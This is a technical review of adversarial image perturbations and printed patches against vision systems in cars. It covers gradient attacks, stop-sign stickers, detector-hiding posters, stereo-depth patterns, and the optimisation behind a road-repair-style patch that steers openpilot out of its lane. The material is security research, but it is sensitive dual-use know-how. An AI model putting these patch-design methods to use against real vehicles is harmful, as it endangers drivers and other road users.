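# Adversarial image perturbations and physical patches against vision-based safety systems

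## How camera images become safety decisions, and how they can be attacked

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that an attacker computes to make a neural network give a wrong output. Some perturbations are too faint for a person to notice. Others are conspicuous, such as an adversarial patch, which confines the change to one region but can alter that region as strongly as the attacker likes. An attacker can print a patch and place it in front of a camera. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found adversarially perturbed images for every network they studied and named them "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013).

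Many cars and robots use a neural network to turn camera images into a few numbers, such as the distance to an obstacle. The rest of the system works from those numbers, including, in some designs, the component meant to stop unsafe actions. If the numbers are wrong, that component can let a dangerous command through even if it has no faults itself.

### From a camera frame to the steering wheel

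Lane centring is driver assistance that steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes the typical design. A front camera takes a frame, and the software crops it to the area of road where the lane lines should be. A neural network outputs points along the left and right lines, and a curve-fitting step joins them into smooth lines. Because lane lines hardly change shape between frames, designers often use recurrent networks, which steady the output by carrying over information from earlier frames. The software uses the fitted lines to calculate a state estimate, which is the set of numbers that perception passes to control, such as the car's offset from the lane centre. A controller then plans a path midway between the lines and calculates the steering angle that best follows it. The actuation step applies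 that angle in small increments, which were at most 0.25° every 10 milliseconds in the production system that Sato and colleagues tested.

Because of that last limit, an attack has to keep working over a long run of frames to push a car out of its lane. If one bad frame leads the controller to demand a 90° turn, then before the next frame arrives the steering can change by only 1.25° and a car travelling at 45 mph can move sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres.

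Lane centring is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it at all times. The company comma.ai, which develops the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, says in its *Limitations* documentation that the driver must keep control of the wheel and be ready to correct the steering at any moment. It also lists tar marks, shadows and road cracks among the things that can disrupt lane centring with no attacker involved. Sato and colleagues took 2.5 seconds as the average driver's reaction time to a road hazard, and calculated that a centred car leaves its lane after drifting 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road. They counted an attack as successful only if the car drifted that far in less than 2.5 seconds.

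A safety filter may also sit between the controller and the wheels. It checks each proposed action and changes it if it would lead to an unsafe state. A post on Princeton's AI blog about assisted motor racing describes the common pattern, in which the human drives freely until the car is about to cross a safety boundary, and then the filter overrides the driver.

openpilot has a check of a simpler sort, which uses no information about the road. A separate microcontroller sits between the driving software and the car and limits the commands that pass. comma.ai's undated post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* claims that none of the system's functional safety depends on the neural network. As a description of the check this seems right: no image can corrupt it. But a limit on how sharply a car may swerve does not keep the car in its lane. comma.ai's page *Safety* puts the limit at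 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation for a sideways deviation of one metre, which is further than the 0.735 metres that Sato and colleagues require and well inside their 2.5 seconds. The comparison is rough, since 2.5 seconds is an average over road hazards in general and a driver with both hands on the wheel may feel a sudden turn sooner.

A filter that takes the car's position as an input can do more, but it is also more exposed to attack. One kind uses a barrier function, a number computed from the car's state that is non-negative as long as the car is safe, such as the distance left before the lane line. The filter lets this distance shrink, but only more and more slowly as it nears zero, so that it never becomes negative. Another kind, called a shield, divides the possible situations into discrete states, uses a model of which states can follow which, and blocks any action that would break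 a formally stated rule.

Both kinds work from the state estimate. For example, a car on a highway might drift 0.6 metres to the right, leaving 0.135 metres before the line. If an attack shifts the estimate 0.4 metres to the left, the filter computes 0.535 metres of room and may pass a rightward command that it should have stopped.

openpilot itself has since moved away from the chain that Sato and colleagues described. According to comma.ai's release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, the models it has shipped since 2021 do not refer to lane lines, and *openpilot 0.10*, from 2025, removed the last hand-designed trajectory optimiser from steering, in training as well as on the road. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe what replaced it: one network extracts features from each frame, and a second, smaller one turns the last two seconds of features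 into a desired curvature and acceleration. The first network still outputs lane lines, but only for display. An attack that bends the displayed lines therefore need not turn the car. On the other hand, Sato and colleagues had to devise a substitute objective because they could not usefully differentiate through the old controller, and a chain of networks running from pixels to curvature seems to remove that obstacle. Only experiments on the newer design can show which of these matters more.

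### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write the image as a list $x$ of $m$ pixel values, each between 0 and 1. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes a classifier $f$ give a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

They solved this approximately with a standard numerical optimiser. On images of handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced one small network's accuracy to zero. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people but left accuracy at 51%, so the direction of the change matters far more than its size.

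Later work mostly turned the problem round. The attacker fixes a pixel budget $\varepsilon$, the most that any pixel value may change, and looks for the most damaging perturbation $\delta$ within it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the right answer, and $L$ for the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used this formulation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* to unify earlier attacks and to define adversarial training, in which the network learns from images perturbed to increase its loss. Someone attacking a lane-centring system can replace $L$ with whatever quantity they want to change, such as the estimated offset.

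The cheapest way to attack the problem is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It has three steps. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Keep only the sign of each entry. Then move every pixel by the full budget in the direction of its sign:

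$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

A toy model calculates the distance in metres between the car and the right-hand lane line as a weighted sum of four pixel values. All four pixels start at 0.50, which gives an output of 0.10 metres. The attacker wants to raise the output and has a budget of 0.02. Because the model is linear, its gradient is the list of weights.

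| Pixel | Weight | Change | New value | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | +0.02 | 0.52 | +0.008 m |
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.02 | 0.48 | +0.006 m |
| 3 | +0.2 | +0.02 | 0.52 | +0.004 m |
| 4 | −0.1 | −0.02 | 0.48 | +0.002 m |

The output rises from 0.10 to 0.12 metres, which is harmless. But real images have many more pixels, and the change to each one moves the output in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues give the total as $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixels and $m$ is now the average size of a weight, not a count of pixels. With 10,000 pixels and an average weight size of 0.002, the same budget moves the output by 0.4 metres, the shift that misled the filter above. Random changes of ±0.02 would mostly cancel out, typically moving the output by about 4 millimetres if the weights are all of equal size.

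"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" includes a linear example, a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. For such a model, the one-step method finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. That budget would be large for photographs, but the digits are nearly black-and-white and people can still read them.

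Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around a given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts some doubt on this explanation. It found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many separate linear pieces, more than paths in random directions do. The one-step method still works often enough to be useful, but it does not reliably find the worst perturbation within the budget, so surviving it is only weak evidence that a network is robust.

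Projected gradient descent is the stronger method. It takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel whose change exceeds the budget back to the limit. On the four-pixel model, taking repeated steps does not strengthen the attack. With $\alpha=0.004$, the pixels reach the limit after five steps, the projection keeps them there, and the output is again 0.12 metres.

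A deep network has many bends, where the gradient changes as a pixel brightens or darkens. The example model has one bend if the weight of pixel 1 is +0.4 until the pixel has brightened by 0.01, and −0.4 after that. The one-step method brightens the pixel by the full 0.02, where its gain and loss cancel, and the output rises by 0.012 metres in total. Projected gradient descent passes the bend on its third step, then moves the pixel back because the gradient has changed sign. After five steps, the output has risen by 0.0152 metres.

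To test how close this method comes to the worst case, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledge that the experiments do not rule out isolated perturbations with much higher losses.

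### Patches and printed patterns

In a patch attack, the attacker changes only one small area of the image but can set the pixels there to any value. The budget $\varepsilon$ does not apply in that area, so a defence designed for faint changes across the whole image may not help.

Printing a pattern brings its own difficulty, because the camera never records quite the pixels that the attacker computed. Distance, angle, light and sensor noise all alter them. Perturbations from the standard methods often stop working after such alterations, as Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) noted in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Their remedy, expectation over transformation, was to put the alterations inside the optimisation. Where $T$ is a distribution of transformations $t$ and $y^*$ is the label the attacker wants, the method looks for the altered pattern $x'$ that does best on average:

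$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^*\mid t(x'))-\lambda\, d(t(x'),t(x))\big].$$

The second term penalises visible difference from the original. At each step, the method draws a new sample of views, averages their gradients, and uses the average to adjust the pattern. For 3D-printed objects, $T$ covered camera distance, rotation, lighting, camera noise and the printer's colour errors.

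Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed an adversarial turtle and an adversarial baseball and photographed each 100 times from varied viewpoints. A standard image classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle, the randomly chosen target, in 82 photographs and identified it correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball as espresso, the target, in 59 photographs and identified it correctly in 10. In simulations of 200 combinations of object and target, the classifier chose the target in 83% of views on average, but far less often for some combinations. Fooling the classifier across a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation.

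In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) optimised a single patch over random positions, sizes, rotations and background images so that it would work in scenes the attacker had never seen. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch beside the banana, the classifier's label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They argued that this happens because a classifier must choose one label for the whole image and the patch is more salient than any real object. They therefore expected an object detector to identify a toaster patch as a toaster and still detect the rest of the scene correctly.

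One reason not to apply classifier results directly to driving is that a lane-detection network outputs the shape of a line, which the attacker has to bend. Driving also complicates expectation over transformation, which draws its views from a distribution that the attacker fixes in advance, because on the road each view depends on how far the attack has already turned the car. Sato and colleagues therefore added a model of the vehicle's motion to the optimisation.

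### What the attacker knows, and where the change enters

Computing a gradient requires the network's weights, and an attack that uses them is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks access to the network's internals and may have to submit images and observe the outputs. Attackers can still construct patches this way. *PatchCleanser* (2021) cites a method that does it by reinforcement learning, a form of guided trial and error.

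A transferred attack avoids both requirements. The attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute network and tries it on the real one, with widely varying success. When Szegedy and colleagues passed perturbed digits between six models, the error rate on models other than the one attacked ranged from 2% to 87%. Between two networks with hidden layers of different sizes, it was 7% in one direction and 20% in the other. Mądry and colleagues also found transferred attacks weaker against a network they had trained to resist attack. Its accuracy on small colour photographs was 46% against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against transferred ones. Brown and colleagues tried their printed patch on a third-party phone app and saw some effect, but only when the patch filled a significant part of the picture.

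An attacker could plausibly get white-box access to the system in a car that is on sale. Sato and colleagues assumed full knowledge of the system, reasoning that an attacker can buy or rent the same car model and reverse-engineer it, or download the code if it is open source.

Attacks also differ in where the change enters the chain. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) tested both digital and physical attacks on small model cars. A camera delivered 30 frames a second, the software cropped and rescaled each one, and a network output a target point on the road, which a simple controller used to set the steering. The digital attacks used the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent to alter the image after cropping, just before it reached the network. This assumes that the attacker has already broken into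 the car's software, and someone with that access can overwrite the steering command directly, which the paper also tested. Digital tests are therefore more useful for measuring how sensitive a network is than for showing what a likely crime would look like.

The physical attack left the software alone and used false lane lines projected onto the floor. These lines are not adversarial perturbations in the strict sense, because they also look real to a person and were not computed against the network. A printed patch does meet that definition and requires no access to the car, but the attacker is limited to colours that a printer can reproduce and to a single fixed pattern for every frame of the car's approach.

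## Tests on the vision network alone: signs, obstacles and distances

The simplest way to test a printed patch is to film it, run the frames through the network and score each output. The network's outputs don't affect how the camera moves, so this test measures how often perception fails but not how a vehicle would respond.

The network's output can be wrong in three ways. The network may put an object in the wrong class, such as labelling a stop sign as a speed limit sign. It may miss an object or report one that does not exist. Or it may recognise the object but get its position or distance wrong. A safety filter that keeps a car away from obstacles can still work if the network labels a lorry as a bus. If the lorry is missing from the state estimate, the filter cannot compute the distance to it, and if the estimated distance is wrong, the filter computes the wrong margin.

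### Stop-sign stickers and the wrong class

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tried to make classifiers read a stop sign as a speed limit from anywhere along a car's approach. Their objective resembles expectation over transformation:

$$\arg\min_{\delta}\ \lambda\|M\cdot\delta\|_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big).$$

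The first term keeps the change $\delta$ small, and NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term averages the loss $J$ for the attacker's chosen label $y^*$ over many pictures $x_i$ of the sign. Some of these were real photographs from different distances and angles, because synthetic changes alone may miss physical effects. The mask $M$, a grid of ones and zeros, confines the change to parts of the sign, in shapes that look like graffiti. $T_i$ turns and scales the change to fit the sign in each picture.

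The white-box attack targeted two classifiers that the team had built. LISA-CNN, a small network for 17 types of American sign, had 91% accuracy on its test set. GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs with American stop signs replacing the German ones, had 95.7%.

For the stationary test, Eykholt and colleagues photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60° to the side. A trial succeeded only if the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label and also labelled a clean sign correctly from the same position. A poster covering the whole sign and a set of black and white stickers each made the LISA-CNN classifier output "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 pictures. Stickers shaped like graffiti words succeeded in 10, and four of the five failures were at the closest distance. Against the GTSRB-CNN classifier, the black and white stickers produced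 "Speed Limit 80" in 12 of 15 pictures.

In the drive-by test, a phone mounted on a car filmed the approach to the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and the team classified every tenth frame. LISA-CNN labelled a clean sign correctly in every sampled frame. The poster made it output the attacker's chosen label in every sampled frame, and the stickers did so in 84.8%. Against GTSRB-CNN, the stickers succeeded in 87.5% of sampled frames.

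In all these tests, a person cropped the picture to the sign before the classifier received it. When the team used partly random crops instead, the stickers made LISA-CNN give the chosen label in 70% of cases and any wrong label in 90%. For GTSRB-CNN, the figures were 60% and 100%. Precise cropping therefore helps an attacker who wants a particular error more than one who would accept any error.

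### Detectors and missing objects

A moving car needs an object detector because nobody crops the picture by hand. The detector is a network that takes in the whole scene and outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that perturbations would fail in this setting because a pattern works only from a narrow range of distances and angles. In their view, a car driving towards a sign would classify it correctly in most frames, so a majority vote over recent frames would give the correct answer.

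In one study, researchers computed patterns to fool YOLO, a fast and widely used detector. They printed 100 signs on A4 paper in clean and altered versions and photographed them from two distances. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those altered by an iterative method. At 1.5 metres, the attack had almost no effect, with detection rates of 28% and 27%. When the researchers drove towards larger printed signs, YOLO rarely failed on the altered ones.

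The A4 test is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. At 1.5 metres YOLO already missed 72% of the clean signs, which left few detections for an attack to prevent. One pattern, computed against a sign classifier with the fast gradient sign method, worked better from further away. It cut YOLO's detections to 70% of the clean rate at 0.5 metres and to 23% at 1.5 metres, though on only 30 signs. Unlike the method used by Eykholt and colleagues, none of the methods averaged over viewpoints.

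In October 2017 the same group responded more directly to the sticker results with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), which ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Eykholt and colleagues' own pictures and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues argued that cropping tightly to a sign and shrinking the crop to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector's boxes are never that exact, so the pattern falls at a different place in each box, and the detector can also use the surrounding scene.

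Lu, Sibai and Fabry had claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune. By December 2017 they had made patterns that fooled both detectors, including on physical objects, although the perturbations had to be large (*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*).

Eykholt's group also went on to detectors, in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). The detector YOLO v2 divides an image into 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each, or 1,805 boxes in all. To hide a stop sign, the attacker has to keep the stop-sign probability below the detection threshold in every box. The team therefore minimised the largest one, where $P$ is the probability of class $y$ in box $b$ of cell $c$:

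$$J_d(x,y)=\max_{c,\,b}\ P\big(c,b,y,f_\theta(x)\big).$$

Their first patterns failed whenever the sign moved to another part of the picture, so they placed and rotated it at random during the optimisation. They then filmed a stop sign covered by a printed poster, or with two stickers on it, starting from 30 feet away and continuing until it left the camera's view. They ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to test whether the attack transferred. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector found no stop sign.

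| Pattern and setting | YOLO v2 (white-box) | Faster R-CNN (transferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) |
| Poster, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Stickers, indoors | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Stickers, outdoors | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

These results counter the claim that no physical pattern could hide a sign from a detector over a range of distances. They are weaker evidence for transfer, which fell sharply outdoors. The counts are also less precise than they look, because neighbouring frames in a few seconds of video are nearly identical.

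The team also tested the reverse error, using stickers that made YOLO v2 report stop signs on a cupboard and an office wall in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. They called this result preliminary, and the attack was more sensitive to the sticker's size and surroundings.

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) made a white-box attack on Faster R-CNN and tried to control which wrong class it reported. They altered only the red part of a stop sign so that people could still read the lettering. In indoor photographs from 15 positions, the sign meant to pass for a person did so in 87% of cases. They also drove towards their printed signs in a car park at 5 to 15 mph, with a real stop sign alongside. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame.

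| Attacker's goal | Frames | Wrong class | Nothing detected | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 190 | 214 | 1 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 161 | 284 | 0 |
| Any error | 367 | 6 | 361 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues designed the attack to make the detector report a wrong class, but the detector found nothing in 859 of the 1,217 frames. A single attack success rate would not show this difference. The attack succeeded in 47% and 36% of frames when measured by the first two goals, but in practically all of them when the goal was to suppress the stop sign.

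The measured success rate also depends on the confidence threshold for counting a detection. Chen and colleagues counted any detection with at least 30% confidence, which made the test harder for the attacker. The version of Faster R-CNN that Eykholt and colleagues used has a default threshold of 80%, so a sign detected with 75% confidence counts as missing. The two papers' percentages are therefore not directly comparable.

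Chen and colleagues' patterns transferred poorly to other detectors. Of seven that they list, six found a stop sign in all 15 indoor pictures of the "any error" sign, and the seventh found one in 12. The "person" sign fooled some of them more often, and one detector found a stop sign in only one picture.

### Stickers and patches since 2025

Each pattern in these attacks suits one object and one network, and newer work has tried to remove both limits. In *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, Etim and Szefer (2025) looked for plain black or white rectangles that would cause an error on any sign when stuck at the same place. Their black-box attack searched exhaustively over sizes and positions. They report that one or two rectangles were almost always enough, and that the classifier's confidence in the wrong label ranged from about 23% to over 95%. The most common wrong label was "pedestrian crossing".

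This result is much narrower than the word "universal" suggests. The classifier was again LISA-CNN, the small network from 2017, tested on three Street View images, one each of a stop, yield and merge sign. Etim and Szefer added the stickers digitally and chose their positions using the same three images on which they scored the attack. The best single black sticker had sides of 40% and 50% of the sign's dimensions. A sticker that large may cause errors as much by covering the sign as by exploiting any particular weakness in the network. Etim and Szefer themselves suggest that larger black stickers work better because they hide more.

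Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised one patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, adjusting the weight given to each, and tested whether it transferred to a third detector, SSD. They also cut pieces out of the patch at random during optimisation so that its effect would not depend on one small area.

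They scored the results by mean average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right, averaged over classes. A detection counts as right only if its box has the correct class and overlaps the true box enough. The score therefore falls with all three kinds of error and does not show which occurred. On MS-COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, SSD scored 52.1% when plain white patches covered part of each object and 32.1% with the new adversarial patch. An older patch optimised on YOLOv5 alone lowered SSD's score to 37.5%, so it already produced most of the transferred effect, and the new method lowered the score by about five more points.

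Knowing more about the target did not always help much. When Zhu and colleagues included SSD in the optimisation, its score fell to 21.0% in one combination of detectors but only to 29.0% and 30.7% in two others. They claim to outperform earlier attacks consistently, but on a second set of photographs the older patch lowered YOLOv5's score slightly more. All these numbers come from patches inserted digitally. Zhu and colleagues also printed patches and filmed them indoors and outdoors, on vehicles and near people, but they show only example pictures from those tests and give no success rates, so their claim of robust physical transfer is much less well supported than their claim of digital transfer.

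### Wrong distances

A network that estimates depth from a single camera has no second view for comparison, so it must rely on learned cues. Early physical attacks on such networks used flat patches, which lose their effect from many angles. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) describes a camouflage texture optimised to cover a whole vehicle. When printed on model vehicles, the texture caused depth errors of more than 10 metres. In *BiTAA*, Zhang, Zhou and Yin (2025) constructed a single perturbation that both impairs object detection and biases single-camera depth estimates, so a designer cannot assume that the detection and depth networks will fail independently.

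Stereo cameras seem safer because they measure distance by geometry. A point appears at slightly different places in the left and right images, and this shift, the disparity $d$, gives the depth $Z=FB/d$, where $F$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ the distance between the cameras. The software finds $d$ by comparing the area around a pixel $x$ with possible matches in the other image and choosing the shift with the lowest matching cost $C(x,d)$. As *DepthVanish* (2025) explains, a pattern that repeats every $s$ pixels makes this choice ambiguous:

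$$C(x,d)\approx C(x,d+ns)\quad\text{for any whole number } n.$$

For example, if the focal length is 1,000 pixels, the cameras are 0.5 metres apart and a striped board is 10 metres away, the true disparity is 50 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 40 and 60 pixels fit almost as well, giving distances of 12.5 and 8.3 metres.

Researchers at the University of Florida and two Japanese universities found this weakness across several sensors, conventional matching algorithms and neural networks, according to the University of Florida press release *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (22 September 2026). In one test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger a response such as braking. Sara Rampazzi, who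 led the work, pointed out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

The release names no models and gives no errors in metres, so the size of the effect is hard to judge until the group presents the study in November at the computer security conference ACM CCS. According to the release, a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, whereas *DepthVanish* found that simple repetition inside a small patch hardly worked, producing an estimate of 7.1 metres at a true distance of 7 metres. Adding regular gaps between the repeated textures made *DepthVanish*'s patches much more effective, including against a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense. The two accounts may well be compatible, since results could depend on the pattern, its size and the matching method.

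*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes a black-box search over types of pattern. Repetition, dense gaps and sharp edges all made the patches more effective, and the patterns also worked on networks that the search had not queried. The tests covered driving photographs, a simulator and vehicles with stereo cameras. In low light, more than 40% of pixels still had a badly wrong disparity.

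*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) found that a texture meant to change the apparent depth of a whole vehicle had little effect unless the optimisation modelled how it would look from each of the two stereo cameras. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested an attack on the camera instead of the scene. In its physical test, two synchronised cameras stood about 3 centimetres apart, one behind a scratched acrylic cover and the other behind a clean one, and the scratches changed the estimated stereo depth in the affected region. This attack requires physical access to the vehicle, but the scratches then stay in the same place in every frame.

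### From frames to driving

A car acts on a sequence of frames, so an attack with the same per-frame success rate can succeed or fail depending on how the software combines them. Suppose an attack hides a stop sign in 85% of frames, independently in each frame. If the car stops after a single detection, it has a 96% chance of stopping within 20 frames. If it requires detections in at least six of the last ten frames, the chance that any given ten frames meet that requirement is about 0.1%. Real failures are not independent. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers did especially badly when part of the sign had left the picture, so the detections clustered near the end of the sequence.

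The distance from the sign at which the failures happen also matters. Eykholt and colleagues' detector videos began 30 feet from the sign. To stop in that distance, a car at 25 mph would have to brake at about 0.7 g, close to an emergency stop, so in ordinary driving it would have had to respond to the sign before the recording began. Chen and colleagues started from about 200 feet, which covers more of the relevant approach, but at car-park speeds.

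Many systems also link detections over time, so they can keep track of an object through a few missed frames. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking makes attacks harder but that carefully designed ones still succeed. A recording also cannot capture the effect of the car's own response. A car that slows down for a suspected obstacle collects more frames over each remaining metre, from positions that the original video may not contain. A brief error in distance could cause hard braking in one system and be smoothed out in another. Eykholt and colleagues accordingly described their tests as attacks on the detector in isolation and left open whether these attacks would compromise a full control pipeline.

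## Closed-loop experiments on lane centring

In a closed-loop test, the network's output moves the vehicle and so changes the next image. Sato and colleagues ran the fullest set of experiments on lane centring. They designed a patch that looks like a stained road repair and bends the lane lines that openpilot detects. Of their four tests, two closed the loop in software, one used a printed patch in front of a stationary camera, and one used a real car but no patch. The attack succeeded in all four, but none of them put a printed patch in front of a moving car.

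### Why a moving car is harder to attack

One bad frame barely moves the car, so the patch has to work for many frames in a row, and each frame depends on how the car moved in response to the earlier ones. If the patch first steers the car left, the camera then films it from further left and at a slight angle, where a pattern that worked from the lane centre may fail. An attacker who computes the patch from a recording of normal driving therefore optimises it for views the camera will not have once the attack starts to work.

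Driving a real car again after every small change to the pattern would give the right views, but the optimisation can take thousands of steps. A driving simulator would need a detailed 3D model of the road and would be slow.

The output is also difficult to attack because it contains no label to change. The lane network in openpilot produced 1,155 numbers per frame, most of them positions and uncertainties for points along three lines. The team could not target the steering angle directly, because a controller sits between the network's output and the steering. The location of the attack is limited too, since the software crops roadside objects out of each frame, as Sato and colleagues pointed out when they presented the work.

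### Computing the patch

The method needs one ordinary recording of a drive along the target road. For each frame $t$, the software converts the image to a bird's-eye view $V_t$ and draws the patch $P$ on it, an operation written $\Lambda$. It then compares the car's state under attack, $S^a_t$ (its position, heading and speed), with its state in the recording, $S^o_t$, and shifts and rotates the bird's-eye view by the difference. Converting the result back to the driver's view and cropping it gives the image that the network would receive:

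$$X_t=\mathrm{ROI}\big(\mathrm{BEV}^{-1}(T(\Lambda(V_t,P),\,S^a_t-S^o_t))\big).$$

openpilot's own code turns $X_t$ into a steering angle $\tau_t$, and a motion model $\mathrm{MM}$ moves the car:

$$S^a_{t+1}=\mathrm{MM}(S^a_t,\tau_t)+\eta_t .$$

The motion model treats the car as a bicycle and needs only a few published dimensions, such as the wheelbase. The random term $\eta_t$ helps the patch tolerate errors in the model. Repeating the two steps produces a whole drive from one recording. The synthetic frames have gaps at their edges, but the cropped middle stays complete even when the car has moved a metre sideways and turned 10°.

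In place of the steering angle, the objective uses the shape of the path that the controller tries to follow. Let $\rho_t(d)$ be the sideways position of that path $d$ metres ahead. If the path bends, a controller that follows it has to turn the wheel, so the attacker adds up the slopes over all points and frames:

$$\min_P\ \mp\sum_t\sum_d \rho_t'(d)\;+\;\lambda\sum_t\|\Omega_t(X_t)\|_p .$$

The sign selects left or right. The second term penalises a conspicuous pattern, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the patch fainter. (The paper puts the sign in front of both terms, which would reward a conspicuous patch in one of the two directions and is presumably a slip.)

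To make the slope differentiable, the team fitted a polynomial to each lane line by least squares, which has an exact formula, and averaged the left and right curves. If both detected lines veer one metre to the left over the next 20 metres, the path between them has an average slope of 0.05, or 0.025 if only one line veers. The real software also used a third predicted line and weighted each line by confidence, so this objective only approximates the steering decision.

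The last step combines the frames. For each frame, the method computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, keeps the part that falls on the patch and maps it to the bird's-eye view, where gradients from different frames line up on the same piece of patch. It then averages the gradients, weighting each frame in proportion to the number of patch pixels in it. Without the weights, early frames would dominate because they show the whole patch, even though it is small and far away. The average only approximates the true gradient, and it ignores how a change to the patch alters the car's later positions. To compensate, the method repeatedly adjusts the patch, simulates the drive again and computes new gradients from the new frames until the simulated car has drifted far enough.

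Several limits keep the patch looking like a road repair. The pattern is grey, can only brighten an asphalt-coloured base, and must stay dimmer than the painted lane lines. In the main tests, the attack could alter only half of the patch's pixels. Where the patch covers a real lane line, the method redraws the line in its true place so people can still see the lane. Sato and colleagues note that the attack would be easier without this last limit.

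### The four tests

| Test | Patch at road scale | Trials | Result | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives, openpilot 0.7.0 | 5.4 m wide, 24–36 m long | 80 scenarios | Left the lane in 97.5–100% | 0.89–0.90 s |
| Miniature scene | 4.8 m wide, 12 m long | 12 light levels, 45 camera positions | Steering demand of 20–26° to the left | Not measured |
| Simulator, openpilot 0.6.6 | 5.4 m wide, 70 m long | 2 scenarios, 18 starting positions each | Collision in 100% | 0.97 s and 1.36 s |
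| Real car, simulator outputs | None | 10 | 10 collisions | Not reported |

For the recorded drives, Sato and colleagues chose 40 ten-second clips with no traffic close ahead, half from highways and half from local roads, and tried to steer the car both left and right in each. They computed a separate patch for each scenario, and each patch began 7 metres ahead of the car in the first frame. With the patch at the faintest of three settings, the car left its lane in 97.5% of scenarios, and at the other two settings it left in every scenario.

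They also compared the method with two simpler attacks. One used expectation over transformation within a single frame, with the same path-bending objective. The other, a stronger form of an earlier sticker attack on a Tesla, drew a straight white line across the same area. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the car left its lane in time.

| Patch length | Dirty road patch | Single-frame averaging | Drawn line |
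|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66.25% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 82.5% | 8.75% | 13.75% |
| 24 m | 90.75% | 21.25% | 31.25% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 53.75% |

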